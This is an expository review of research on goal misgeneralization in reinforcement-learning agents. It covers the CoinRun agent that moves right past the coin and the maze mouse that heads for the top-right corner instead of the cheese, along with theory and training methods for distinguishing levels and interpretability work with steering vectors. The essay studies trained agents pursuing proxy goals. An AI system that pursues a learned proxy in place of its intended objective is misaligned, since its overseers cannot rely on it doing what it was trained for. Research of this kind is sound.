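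| Change to the level | Steers for the end wall | Steers for the furthest point right | Responds by moving right | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin placed in mid-level | Runs past it | Runs past it | Runs past it | Usually ran past it |
| End wall made permeable | Stops or comes back | Goes through | Goes through | Went through, 114 times out of 114 |
| Way forward begins to the left | Goes left first | Goes left first | Gets stuck | Not part of the experiment |

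The last row is the CoinRun version of the blocked route in the mouse's maze and has the same weakness. An agent that has no memory and sees only its surroundings might fail to find the detour even if it was trying to reach a particular place. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, mentions two other ways to distinguish "always travel to the right" from "go to the end". The agent can start somewhere other than the left edge, or the level can end somewhere other than the right edge.

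The skill reading, like the goal reading, can explain how the agent avoids obstacles on levels it has never seen. Its success there rules out a memorised list of moves, but the skill could consist of responses to what is in view. Rules such as "jump when a buzzsaw is close" and "otherwise go right" work on new levels as well as old ones. The agent can therefore be very flexible in how it gets past obstacles without being flexible about where it goes.

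Hilton and colleagues found that they could disable some of these responses separately. They edited their network's weights by hand to make it blind to buzzsaws. Collisions with buzzsaws then ended 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. A second edit, which made it blind to enemies moving left, raised deaths from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. The edits show that the network's perception has separable parts, but not whether a goal connects them, because an agent with only separate skills and a goal-seeking agent would both run into buzzsaws they could not see.

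The mistakes that Armstrong and colleagues illustrate slightly favour the skill reading. In one level the standard agent stays stuck on the left, away from a group of monsters, and never reaches the coin or the end. Its responses to danger seem to cancel its tendency to go right. An agent trying to reach a distant place would have reason to try something else, unless it lacked the skill to get past the monsters.

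One could still say the actor has a goal by inventing a reward for each step to the right, but this wouldn't change any prediction about the levels tested so far. "A tendency to move right, combined with skill at avoiding obstacles" therefore describes the actor's behavior without assuming more than the evidence supports.

### Why training might favour "move right"

jbkjr and Langosco suggest that this policy wins because it is simple in terms of actions: the agent just moves as far right as possible. To pursue the coin, a network must also recognise a small object in the picture and change its course accordingly. Langosco and colleagues add that a proxy may be easier to learn if it pays off more often than the intended target. In CoinRun, a rightward move brings the agent closer to the reward at almost every step of a successful run, whereas the coin is in view only near the end.

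*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives a more general argument based on counting the weight settings that produce a goal. A simple goal should fix fewer of the network's weights than a complicated one, leaving more ways to set the rest. In three dimensions, for example, fixing one number leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, so a search from a random point is more likely to run into the surface. The post presents this as a guess and proposes some experiments, such as disturbing a trained network, retraining it and seeing where it ends up. One commenter thought the order in which a network learns things might matter more than the number of settings that work.

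Shimi objected that agents in another of the project's experiments learned to go to the top-right corner of a maze, which is much more complicated than moving right. Simplicity of actions therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless finding the corner is still simpler than finding the cheese. The 2% result also suggests that the preference for "move right" is not very strong, since an incentive worth less than 1% of the reward was enough to shift most of the behaviour.

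### Looking for the coin inside the network

If the actor does not respond to the coin, the network may have failed to detect it, or may detect it without using the information. Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature, a pattern of activations that occurs when a coin is in view, in the third of the five convolutional layers their network uses to process the image. On ordinary levels, the coin also appeared to raise the critic's estimate.

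jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis with moved coins and got a less tidy result. Several features now responded to coins together with something else, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none responded to the coin independently of its surroundings. The coin generally no longer raised the estimate. Hilton pointed out a complication: the network had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different. Some of the change may therefore be due to the graphics.

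In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help. Whenever its action probabilities were too evenly spread, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the next move. The first agent asked most often at the right-hand wall and rarely when it came across the coin mid-level. One interpretation the researchers offer is that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training ended every level at the coin, so the network never learned what to do at a wall without one.

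Trinh and colleagues then trained two helpers to decide when the second agent should take over. One helper received the picture itself and called in the second agent in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activations in the first agent's second-to-last layer and called in the second agent in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The researchers infer that the first agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

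That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so calling for help at ledges was a good strategy whether or not the activations contained information about the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from those activations would be a more direct test. The result is still compatible with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found. An early layer may detect the coin and later layers may discard that information, because the actor doesn't need it to choose its moves when the coin is always at the end.

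Two studies from 2025 also examine CoinRun networks, but their training sets are too small to help much here. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares what five kinds of agent attend to, using only ten levels. In Hilton and colleagues' ratings, people could interpret about 20% of the features in a network trained on 100 levels and 84% in one trained on 100,000, so ten levels are unlikely to produce a clear coin feature. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) uses 3,000 CoinRun agents, each trained on only 20 levels, to predict from a network's weights how well it will do on new levels. That score measures competence. Moving the coin for these agents would reveal little about their targets, because many would probably die or get stuck before reaching it.

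## The maze agent when the cheese is moved

A maze is better than a platform level for testing whether an agent is moving in a particular direction or heading for a particular place. In CoinRun, "move right" and "get to the end of the level" required the same moves on every level tested, but the path to a corner of a maze often starts by leading away from it.

### The empty corner

Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment in Maze, another Procgen game, following an idea of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. The standard game puts the cheese on a random square, but the researchers kept it in the top-right corner throughout training. They trained the same kind of network as in CoinRun, again on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When they moved the cheese to random squares, the agent ignored it and found its way to the corner.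 Agents trained from other random seeds did the same, although the paper gives no count of how often.

Kruskal's algorithm generates the mazes by connecting the open squares without creating loops, so exactly one route links any two squares and every wrong turn leads to a dead end. The small maze from the first section has this form once a wall fills D5. The mouse must then walk two squares down from C3, away from the corner, before it can get round to E5. The reflex, which goes up if it can and otherwise right, gets stuck on C5. Routes in these mazes routinely begin in the wrong direction, a case that was never tested in CoinRun.

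A memorised list of moves would also fail because the walls change. In a maze without loops, a mouse that keeps its left side to a wall would pass every square given enough time, so it would find the cheese wherever it lay. The trained agent left the cheese uneaten, so it was not following a wall either.

The best remaining description of the maze agent is a corner-walker, a policy that fits its route to the walls and ends up in one place. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the corner a location proxy and CoinRun's "move right" a directional one. The family of rewards in their gridworld test includes corners but not directions, and they modelled the test's scripted goal-misgeneralization paths on the maze agent.

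The corner is a goal only in a fairly limited sense, though. Every training level rewarded the mouse for reaching the top-right corner of a maze from this same generator, so the test required no route-finding that the network had not practised in training. The network might, for example, have learned to recognise dead ends and follow whatever path is left, with the corner built in as the end point. Such a network would steer for the corner but might fail in a different kind of maze.

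### A wider region for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a square region in the top-right corner. They varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares, in mazes up to 25 squares wide. The wider the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

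If the region is 5 squares wide and the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the cheese is exactly in the corner in 1 level out of 25. If the region is 16 squares wide, that falls to 1 in 256. A mouse that walked to the corner square and stayed there would fail nearly all its training levels, so training cannot have produced that behavior. The trained mouse must be able to find the cheese inside the region but still tend to go to the corner when the cheese is outside it.

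One policy of this kind heads for the corner while it is far away and for the cheese once it is close. It would lose very little return in training, because the game rewards speed only through the discount factor of 0.999. A 40-step detour lowers the return by about 4% (0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96). Such a policy might explain why an agent trained with the 5-by-5 region sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

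Shah and colleagues trained agents in CoinRun with the coin only at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, and the agents did well wherever the coin was. In CoinRun, though, the coin always lay ahead of the agent, so an agent that kept moving right could still pick it up. In a maze, a mouse that has taken the branch to the corner may have to walk a long way back for the cheese.

### How rare the telling levels can be

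How many levels with the cheese elsewhere does training need? Abdel Sadek and colleagues start from the distinction between non-distinguishing levels, in which a policy loses nothing by pursuing the proxy as well as possible, and distinguishing levels, in which it can lose. They measure the possible loss with a constant C. A level is C-distinguishing if, for some policy π that is optimal for the proxy,

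max V(intended) − V(intended; π) > C.

In the small maze, a level with the cheese on E5 is non-distinguishing. With the cheese on E1, the best possible return is 0.99⁷, about 0.93, and the corner-walker gets 0, so that level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.93.

The definition is deliberately one-sided. A level is distinguishing if training on it can penalise a policy for pursuing the proxy, whether or not it can penalise one for pursuing the cheese. If walls enclose the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because no policy can earn any reward. If walls cut the mouse off from the corner but not from the cheese, all policies are equally good at reaching the corner, including those that avoid the cheese, so the level is distinguishing.

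Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share under the new conditions, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Let ε be the training tolerance, the amount by which a trained policy may fall short of the best average return. Returns run from 0 to 1. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

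- is within ε of the best average return in training,
- is optimal for the proxy under the new conditions, and
- falls more than βC short of the best return for the intended target there.

The proof constructs this policy to do what is best for the proxy on every level, but in a way that is bad for the intended target on distinguishing levels. By definition, the policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

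Suppose the best return is 0.90 on every level, 2% of training levels are distinguishing, and the tolerance is 0.03. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.90 on 98% of the levels and nothing on the others, which averages 0.882. This is 0.018 short of the best score, which is within the tolerance, so training may stop there. Now suppose that 95% of the levels it meets later are distinguishing. Its average drops to 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, while a mouse that goes to the cheese would still average 0.90. With C = 0.8, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of more than 0.76, and the actual shortfall is 0.855.

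The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. A mouse that always goes to the cheese also scores within the tolerance, and the theorem doesn't account for the network's bias towards either policy. No one knows the value of ε for a real training run in advance, so whether rare levels are enough in practice has to be tested by experiment.

### Training on the worst levels

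A rare failure barely lowers the average return, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against the worst case. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy gets. Minimax regret training aims to find the policy that does best against an adversary who knows the policy and chooses the mix of levels on which its regret is highest. In the example above, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.90 on every distinguishing level. The adversary would choose only those levels, and the shortfall would grow from 0.018 to 0.90.

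By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels from the same space. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A trained policy within ε of this therefore loses at most ε on the adversary's mix, and no more on any other mix, because the adversary chose the worst one.

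This guarantee depends on the adversary finding the distinguishing levels and on the reward being correct there. It is also weaker when the agent sees only part of a level. If two levels look alike but require opposite moves, no policy can avoid regret on both. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once an agent has reached the lowest attainable bound on regret across all levels, the adversary offers only levels on which regret cannot fall further. Learning can then stall on other levels where the agent could still improve. This could happen in a game like CoinRun, where the agent sees only its surroundings.

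An adversary that picks levels with low returns does not work, because it tends to pick levels that no agent can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this on the corner task, the cheese was walled off in about 80% of the levels the adversary collected in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents did not even learn to reach cheese in the corner. Picking levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero on an impossible level.

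### Three tasks and their thresholds

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt three of Langosco and colleagues' tasks as gridworlds of 13 by 13 squares. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, so the mazes can have loops. The mouse starts on a random square in both training and testing, and the network sees the whole level. An agent that reaches the corner from many starting points and through many layouts gives better evidence that the corner is its destination than one tested only with new walls.

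In the first task, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, which is the proxy, and touching either one ends the level. In the third, the mouse earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. With 3 keys and 10 chests, collecting every key is nearly always useful. With 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

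The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Ordinary training sampled levels from the fixed mix, while the regret-seeking methods could sample some levels more often.

| Task | Usual training level | Test level | Share that ordinary training needed | Result of regret-seeking training |
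|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% | Worked at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret, but could fail with estimated regret |

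A threshold of 10% is high compared with CoinRun, where an incentive worth less than 1% of the reward was enough to shift most of the behaviour. A mouse that earns nothing on 5% of its training levels loses about 5% of the available reward, yet ordinary training in the corner task left losses of roughly this size uncorrected. The comparison with CoinRun is loose because the two teams used different games and Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the learning rate ten times lower, but it suggests that the difficulty of replacing a proxy varies a lot between tasks.

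The dish task shows one reason for this. The network receives each level as a stack of yes-or-no grids, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. To make the dish more conspicuous, the researchers marked its position in six identical grids. When they used only one, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. The extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish. The reward and the mazes were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how easily the network picks up each object, a kind of leaning that Theorem 1 leaves out.

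Longer training also helped a little. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of training levels in the dish task, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seekers as it continued past the usual 200 million steps, as expected if more training lowers the tolerance ε. The benefit shrank when distinguishing levels were rarer, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-seeking methods achieved in 200 million.

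The position of the cheese in the rare levels also matters. In a variant of the corner task, the researchers placed the cheese in those levels within a region around the corner and varied the region's width. Ordinary training did badly at every width, while agents trained with some of the regret-seeking methods learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. A wider region had helped ordinary training in Langosco and colleagues' sweep, but there every training level used the region. Here only a small share did, and the rest still had the cheese in the corner.

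### Letting regret choose the levels

The two regret-seeking methods are practical approximations of the adversary. The simpler one, prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels on which the current policy seems to have high regret, and trains only on those levels. The other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could create more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

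Both methods need a level's best possible return to calculate regret. The researchers tried computing it exactly with a path-finding algorithm, which is possible in a small gridworld but not in most real tasks. They also tried estimating it with the highest return the agent had achieved on that level.

As distinguishing levels became rarer, the regret-seeking methods found fewer of them to train on, and most eventually failed. Prioritized replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust. ACCEL with exact regret worked on all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 1 distinguishing level in 100,000. At a share of zero, the condition under which the 2022 maze agent trained, there are no distinguishing levels for these methods to train on more often. ACCEL still succeeded at zero if its edits could move the cheese, but someone has to decide that the cheese's position should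 vary.

With estimated regret, both methods failed on keys and chests, choosing distinguishing levels no more often than the fixed mix did. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 2.9, but the mouse spends most of its time on keys, averages 0.9 and has never got more than 1.0. Its true regret is 2.0, but the estimate is only 0.1, so the method gives this level low priority. A lucky high return would correct the estimate, but the mouse rarely gets one because chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels. The method can therefore miss the failures of an agent with the wrong target if the agent never gets a return much higher than its average.

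### A map of the successes

The average return doesn't show which cheese positions cause trouble, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mapped the returns of individual networks. For each training setting in the corner task, they tested the first of eight networks in one maze, keeping the walls and starting square the same and placing the cheese in 122 different squares. They coloured each square by the return the mouse got when the cheese was there.

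The area where the mouse reached the cheese generally grew when training included more distinguishing levels or used a more advanced method. Many networks still reached the cheese on some squares and missed it on others, and some maps had isolated blind spots. Many of the networks seem to fall between a mouse with a general ability to find cheese, which should succeed wherever it can find a route, and one that only goes to the corner, which should succeed only there and on the way.

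A mouse on its way to the corner eats any cheese it walks over, just as the CoinRun agent hits coins by accident, so success on those squares of the maps doesn't show which target it was pursuing. The colours also show only the return. A mouse that missed the cheese may have gone to the corner or may have got stuck, and only the first would be goal misgeneralization. The measurements over many levels favour the first explanation, since agents with low returns for the cheese generally had high returns for the corner.

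### The same skill with another target

In both cheese tasks, agents did well on ordinary levels at every share of distinguishing levels and with every method, ordinary or regret-seeking. The share changed where the mouse went, but not its ability to get through a maze. One possible explanation is that the network has one part that finds routes and another that specifies the target, and that a few levels are enough to replace the second. If so, this would strongly support the goal reading.

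However, the experiment does not show one target replacing another in a network that keeps its skill, because the researchers trained a new network from scratch for each share of distinguishing levels. A simpler explanation is the make-up of the training set. Finding a way past walls helps on almost every level, while choosing the cheese over the corner helps only on distinguishing levels. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, the network gets about a hundred times as much practice at getting past walls as at choosing the cheese. Any learner would probably learn to get past walls more reliably, whether it had a goal or only a collection of responses. The result shows that the maze skill is not tied to the corner, since the same kind of network can learn it with either target.

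Brown and Young come closer to testing a replacement, because they retrained the same networks. Their agents learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Most of them then trained for another 3 million steps to reach a second object. Afterwards, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

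The agents kept their preferences from the first stage, even for colours and shapes that the second object did not have. This suggests that the networks did not have a single slot for their target, because the second object should then have replaced the first. When the two objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents came to value that feature more. They valued the second object's other feature much less than they would have if the objects had shared nothing.

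The preferences were nevertheless orderly. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the rest. For 89.73% of those remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with about half for guessing. One would expect this result if the agent ranked outcomes and steered for the better one, but also if each colour and shape attracted it with its own fixed strength, which would not require any overall goal.

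On either account, the target looks more like a set of weights that training can shift gradually than a single setting. This would explain why the corner kept its influence as the cheese region grew, and why many of the maps are patchy. A few per cent of distinguishing levels would only need to change the relative weights of the cheese and the corner, and the network could still find its way through the maze as before.

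## Inside one maze network

If the cheese and the corner each attract the agent with their own strength, something inside the network should correspond to each. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for this in one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They chose the one trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is outside that region, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and gives a probability to each of five actions, the four moves and staying put. The agent always starts in the bottom-left corner.

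### The decision square

These mazes have no loops, so only one route leads to the cheese and only one to the top-right corner. The two routes usually share their first stretch, and Mini and colleagues call the square where they split the decision square. Until the mouse reaches that square, an observer cannot tell from the mouse's moves whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square.

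The researchers ran the network once in each of 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, was right 82.4% of the time when it used three distances:

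- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The larger any of these is, the less likely the mouse is to reach the cheese.

An efficient cheese-seeker would care only about the number of steps to the cheese. In the small maze from the first section, with the cheese on E5 and the extra wall on D5, C5 is two squares from the cheese in a straight line, but the mouse needs ten steps to reach it from there. C1 is about 4.5 squares away but only six steps from the cheese, so the mouse would get there sooner from C1.

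The same holds for a mouse with two fixed targets. If the cheese is worth v₁ and lies m steps away, and the corner is worth v₂ and lies n steps away, the mouse compares

v₁γᵐ with v₂γⁿ.

Straight-line distance does not appear in either term. Even the number of steps should hardly matter, because with γ at 0.999 a long detour barely reduces the discounted reward. Path length should determine the choice only if the mouse values the cheese and the corner almost equally. Distance affects this mouse much more than that, so the mouse is not comparing two fixed rewards at the discount it trained with.

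Of the three distances, the cheese's distance from the corner contributes most to the prediction. Without it, accuracy drops from 82.4% to 75.9%. Removing either of the other two lowers accuracy by less than one point, because they are strongly correlated (0.886) and each can largely replace the other. To separate their effects, Mini and colleagues edited a maze to lengthen the route from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese, so path length has an effect of its own.

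The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is less certain. In comments on the forum post that first reported the results, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Turner, Grietzer and colleagues wrote that this distance failed to predict the choice in some regressions on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also tested the three distances as predictors for 13 of Langosco and colleagues' networks, including this one, that had been trained with cheese regions of different widths. In all 13, the network was less likely to choose the cheese when the path to it was longer and when it was farther from the corner. Greater straight-line distance from the decision square had the same effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

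### Several context-dependent goals

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". They mean that it can pursue either the cheese or the corner, and that features of the maze determine which. They reason that if the network chose at random, nobody could predict its choice from the maze.

That argument rules out chance, but not the skill reading. If the network had learned to approach cheese that is nearby and well toward the top right of the maze, and otherwise to follow passages leading up and right, its choices would be just as predictable. Every rewarded approach to cheese in training ended in the top-right region, so a learned response should be strongest there.

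Turner and colleagues had expected something like this. They were working from shard theory, a view of reinforcement learning which holds that a trained agent consists of many "shards", influences on its decisions that become active in particular circumstances. These should resemble the circumstances in which the agent earned rewards in training. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether visual closeness to the cheese matters after controlling for path length. A successful prediction made in advance is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards, but the effect they predicted is the least secure of the three.

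Two goals also do not fully describe the behaviour. In some mazes the mouse settles in a dead end below the corner instead of going to the cheese or the corner. Turner and colleagues at first treated these cases as exceptions, but later decided this was a mistake.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A convolutional network processes a picture by sliding small filters across it. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations laid out like the picture, so an activation at the top left mostly reflects what is at the top left of the maze. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high activations are at the cheese's location and move with it. The clearest example is channel 55.

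A channel can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. To find out whether the mouse's choice depends on these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their contents:

1. They ran the network on one maze and recorded its likeliest move at the decision square.
2. They ran it on a second maze with different walls and recorded the activations in the 11 channels.
3. They ran it on the first maze again, overwrote the 11 channels with the recorded values and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

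If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the mouse's most likely move should not change when the second maze has its cheese in the same place. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 11% of those cases, so the channels also carry some other information. When the cheese was somewhere else, the move changed in 40% of cases. We would not expect 100%, because the other location may lie down the same branch and this mouse often ignores cheese anyway.

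A second version of the test gave a much weaker result. This version measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Turner and colleagues wrote that the difference was smaller than they would have expected if the channels carried only the cheese's location. Part of the reason is probably that most squares are in corridors or dead ends, where the sensible move rarely depends on the cheese. But that would shrink both figures in the first row by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged, and the ratio fell from 3.6 at the decision square to 1.4 here. Overwriting the channels must therefore cause small changes on many squares regardless of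 where the cheese is. One reader suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse visits it, which would reduce the influence of changes that don't affect where the mouse ends up.

The decision-square result is more relevant because the mouse has a choice to make there. The whole-maze result is a reason to doubt that the 11 channels encode only the cheese's location.

### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

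If the later layers use these channels to find the cheese, writing a false location into them should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese.

Changing activations did not work everywhere, and it was harder to send the mouse to locations farther from the route to the top-right corner. In the comments on the forum post, a member of the team made a rough guess that changing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top-left corner about 50% of the time and to the bottom-right about 14% of the time.

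For a measurement, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the edited network favoured the direct path to each square. For a path of t steps, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right moves:

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy makes move a on square s. Taking the mean makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are lower than they may look. On a ten-step path with a score of 0.695, the mouse has less than a 3% chance of making all ten moves without a single stray one (0.695¹⁰ ≈ 0.026), although it can stray and still arrive.

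Placing real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network, which they did not identify, also respond to the cheese's location.

A commenter on the forum post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" instead of its belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's belief but not its motivation. A team member replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place, including the part that identifies the place. Another answer was that the channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For example, an edit to channel 42 affected a smaller part of the maze than the same edit to channel 55.

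The commenter's interpretation seems the safer one for channel 55, because a mouse with a goal and a mouse that had merely learned to approach nearby cheese would both go to the wrong place if given a false location. But the experiment does show that the layers after the channel can take a location that no cheese occupies and produce moves that lead there through that particular maze. Neither the replay policy from the first section nor the reflex has such an input, so this kind of edit could not redirect them.

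### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team had another way of changing where the mouse goes, which does not require knowing what any channel does. A steering vector is a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer, that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the network runs. To make the cheese vector, they put the mouse on its starting square and ran the network twice, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it. The difference between the two sets of activations is the vector:

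v = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start).

Then they let the mouse move and subtracted v from the activations at every step. If there were only two activations, they might be (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, so v would be (1, 1). If the activations at a later square were (2, 3), the remaining layers would receive (1, 2).

On the starting square, subtracting v restores exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the effect there is trivial. On other squares, the activations differ because the mouse has moved, so the same subtraction was not guaranteed to work, but it mostly did. In 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size did not have this effect and made the mouse's movements incoherent.

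Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, but adding it would change nothing if the network already detects the cheese. Two observations support this. A cheese vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first, and usually fails otherwise. Subtracting the vector also often produces the same moves as removing the cheese from the picture, with exceptions in a few mazes.

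In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner described a second vector. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when it could get closer to the extreme corner of the picture. Turner therefore took a maze, opened a corridor to that corner, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this top-right vector in the original maze made the mouse go to the corner more often, including in mazes where it had settled in a dead end. Subtracting the vector did almost nothing, and Turner wrote that he did not know why.

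| Vector | How the two recorded mazes differ | When subtracted | When added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | Cheese present, cheese absent | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese | Little or no effect |
| Top-right vector | Way to the extreme corner open, way closed | Little or no effect | Mouse goes to the corner more often |

Grietzer's suggestion can be extended to explain both rows. The test mazes contain cheese, so adding the cheese vector only repeats what is already there, while subtracting it removes something. The top-right vector has the opposite pattern because the mazes generally have no corridor to the extreme corner. Adding it supplies something missing, and subtracting it has nothing to remove. If this is right, adding the cheese vector should attract the mouse in a maze without cheese. The channel 55 experiments suggest it would, since those edits attracted the mouse in mazes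 from which the researchers had removed the cheese.

On this explanation, both vectors change what the network detects in the maze without changing its preferences. Mini and colleagues instead hypothesize that the network represents the corner's priority and that the top-right vector raises it. That would fit the goal reading better, but it also implies that subtracting the vector should lower the priority, which it doesn't do.

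The two vectors can also work together. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The researchers had expected that the two changes might interfere, but the changes mostly did not, so the influences of the cheese and the corner seem to be at least partly separate at this point in the network.

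Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, after predicting with 80% confidence that it would work on at least seven. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the one with a 2-by-2 training region. The only network this excludes is the one from the original corner experiment, which ignores cheese.

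### From a location to a direction

The 11 channels are about halfway through the network, and later layers must turn locations into moves. A forum post from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, examined the last convolutional layer. The post compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese began with a move up in one and a move right in the other. The activations of channel 121 summed to about 36 when the way to the cheese was up, and to no more than about 10 when it was in any other direction. Channel 73 behaved the same way for moves to the right.

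At decision squares where the total for channel 121 was above 30 and the cheese was in the training region, the way to the cheese was up in 99.5% of cases, and the mouse's most likely move was up in 99.7%. When the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely move was still up in 95.1% of cases, but the way to the cheese was up in only 39.1%. In the remaining cases, the way to the corner was up. The channel thus has the same effect on the mouse in both conditions, but when the cheese is outside the training region, the channel often responds to the way to the corner instead of the way to the cheese.

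To check that the channel causes the moves, the author put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. It succeeded in 15.7% of the mazes where it had failed before the edit, and failed in 3.5% where it had succeeded. This confirms that the channel makes the mouse go up, but not that the edit made the mouse better at pursuing cheese. Anything that hinders moving up should help when the cheese is at the bottom and the competing target is at the top. The same edit would presumably make the mouse find the cheese less often if the cheese were at the top left.

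The author hypothesizes that many components each push for a particular move, some because of the cheese and some because of the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. The mouse then makes the move with the largest total. No single part of the network would hold "the goal", which fits the skill reading. But each push still depends on where the cheese or the corner is and on the walls in between, and the post does not explain how earlier layers compute this.

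*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) reports a further study of the same network, in 15-by-15 mazes with no walls. Its author expected the mouse to head for the top-right corner from everywhere, but it did so only near the edges and other corners, and showed no clear direction in the middle. Adding cheese changed the mouse's moves near the cheese but hardly affected them farther away. The cheese's effect on the network's later layers also shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

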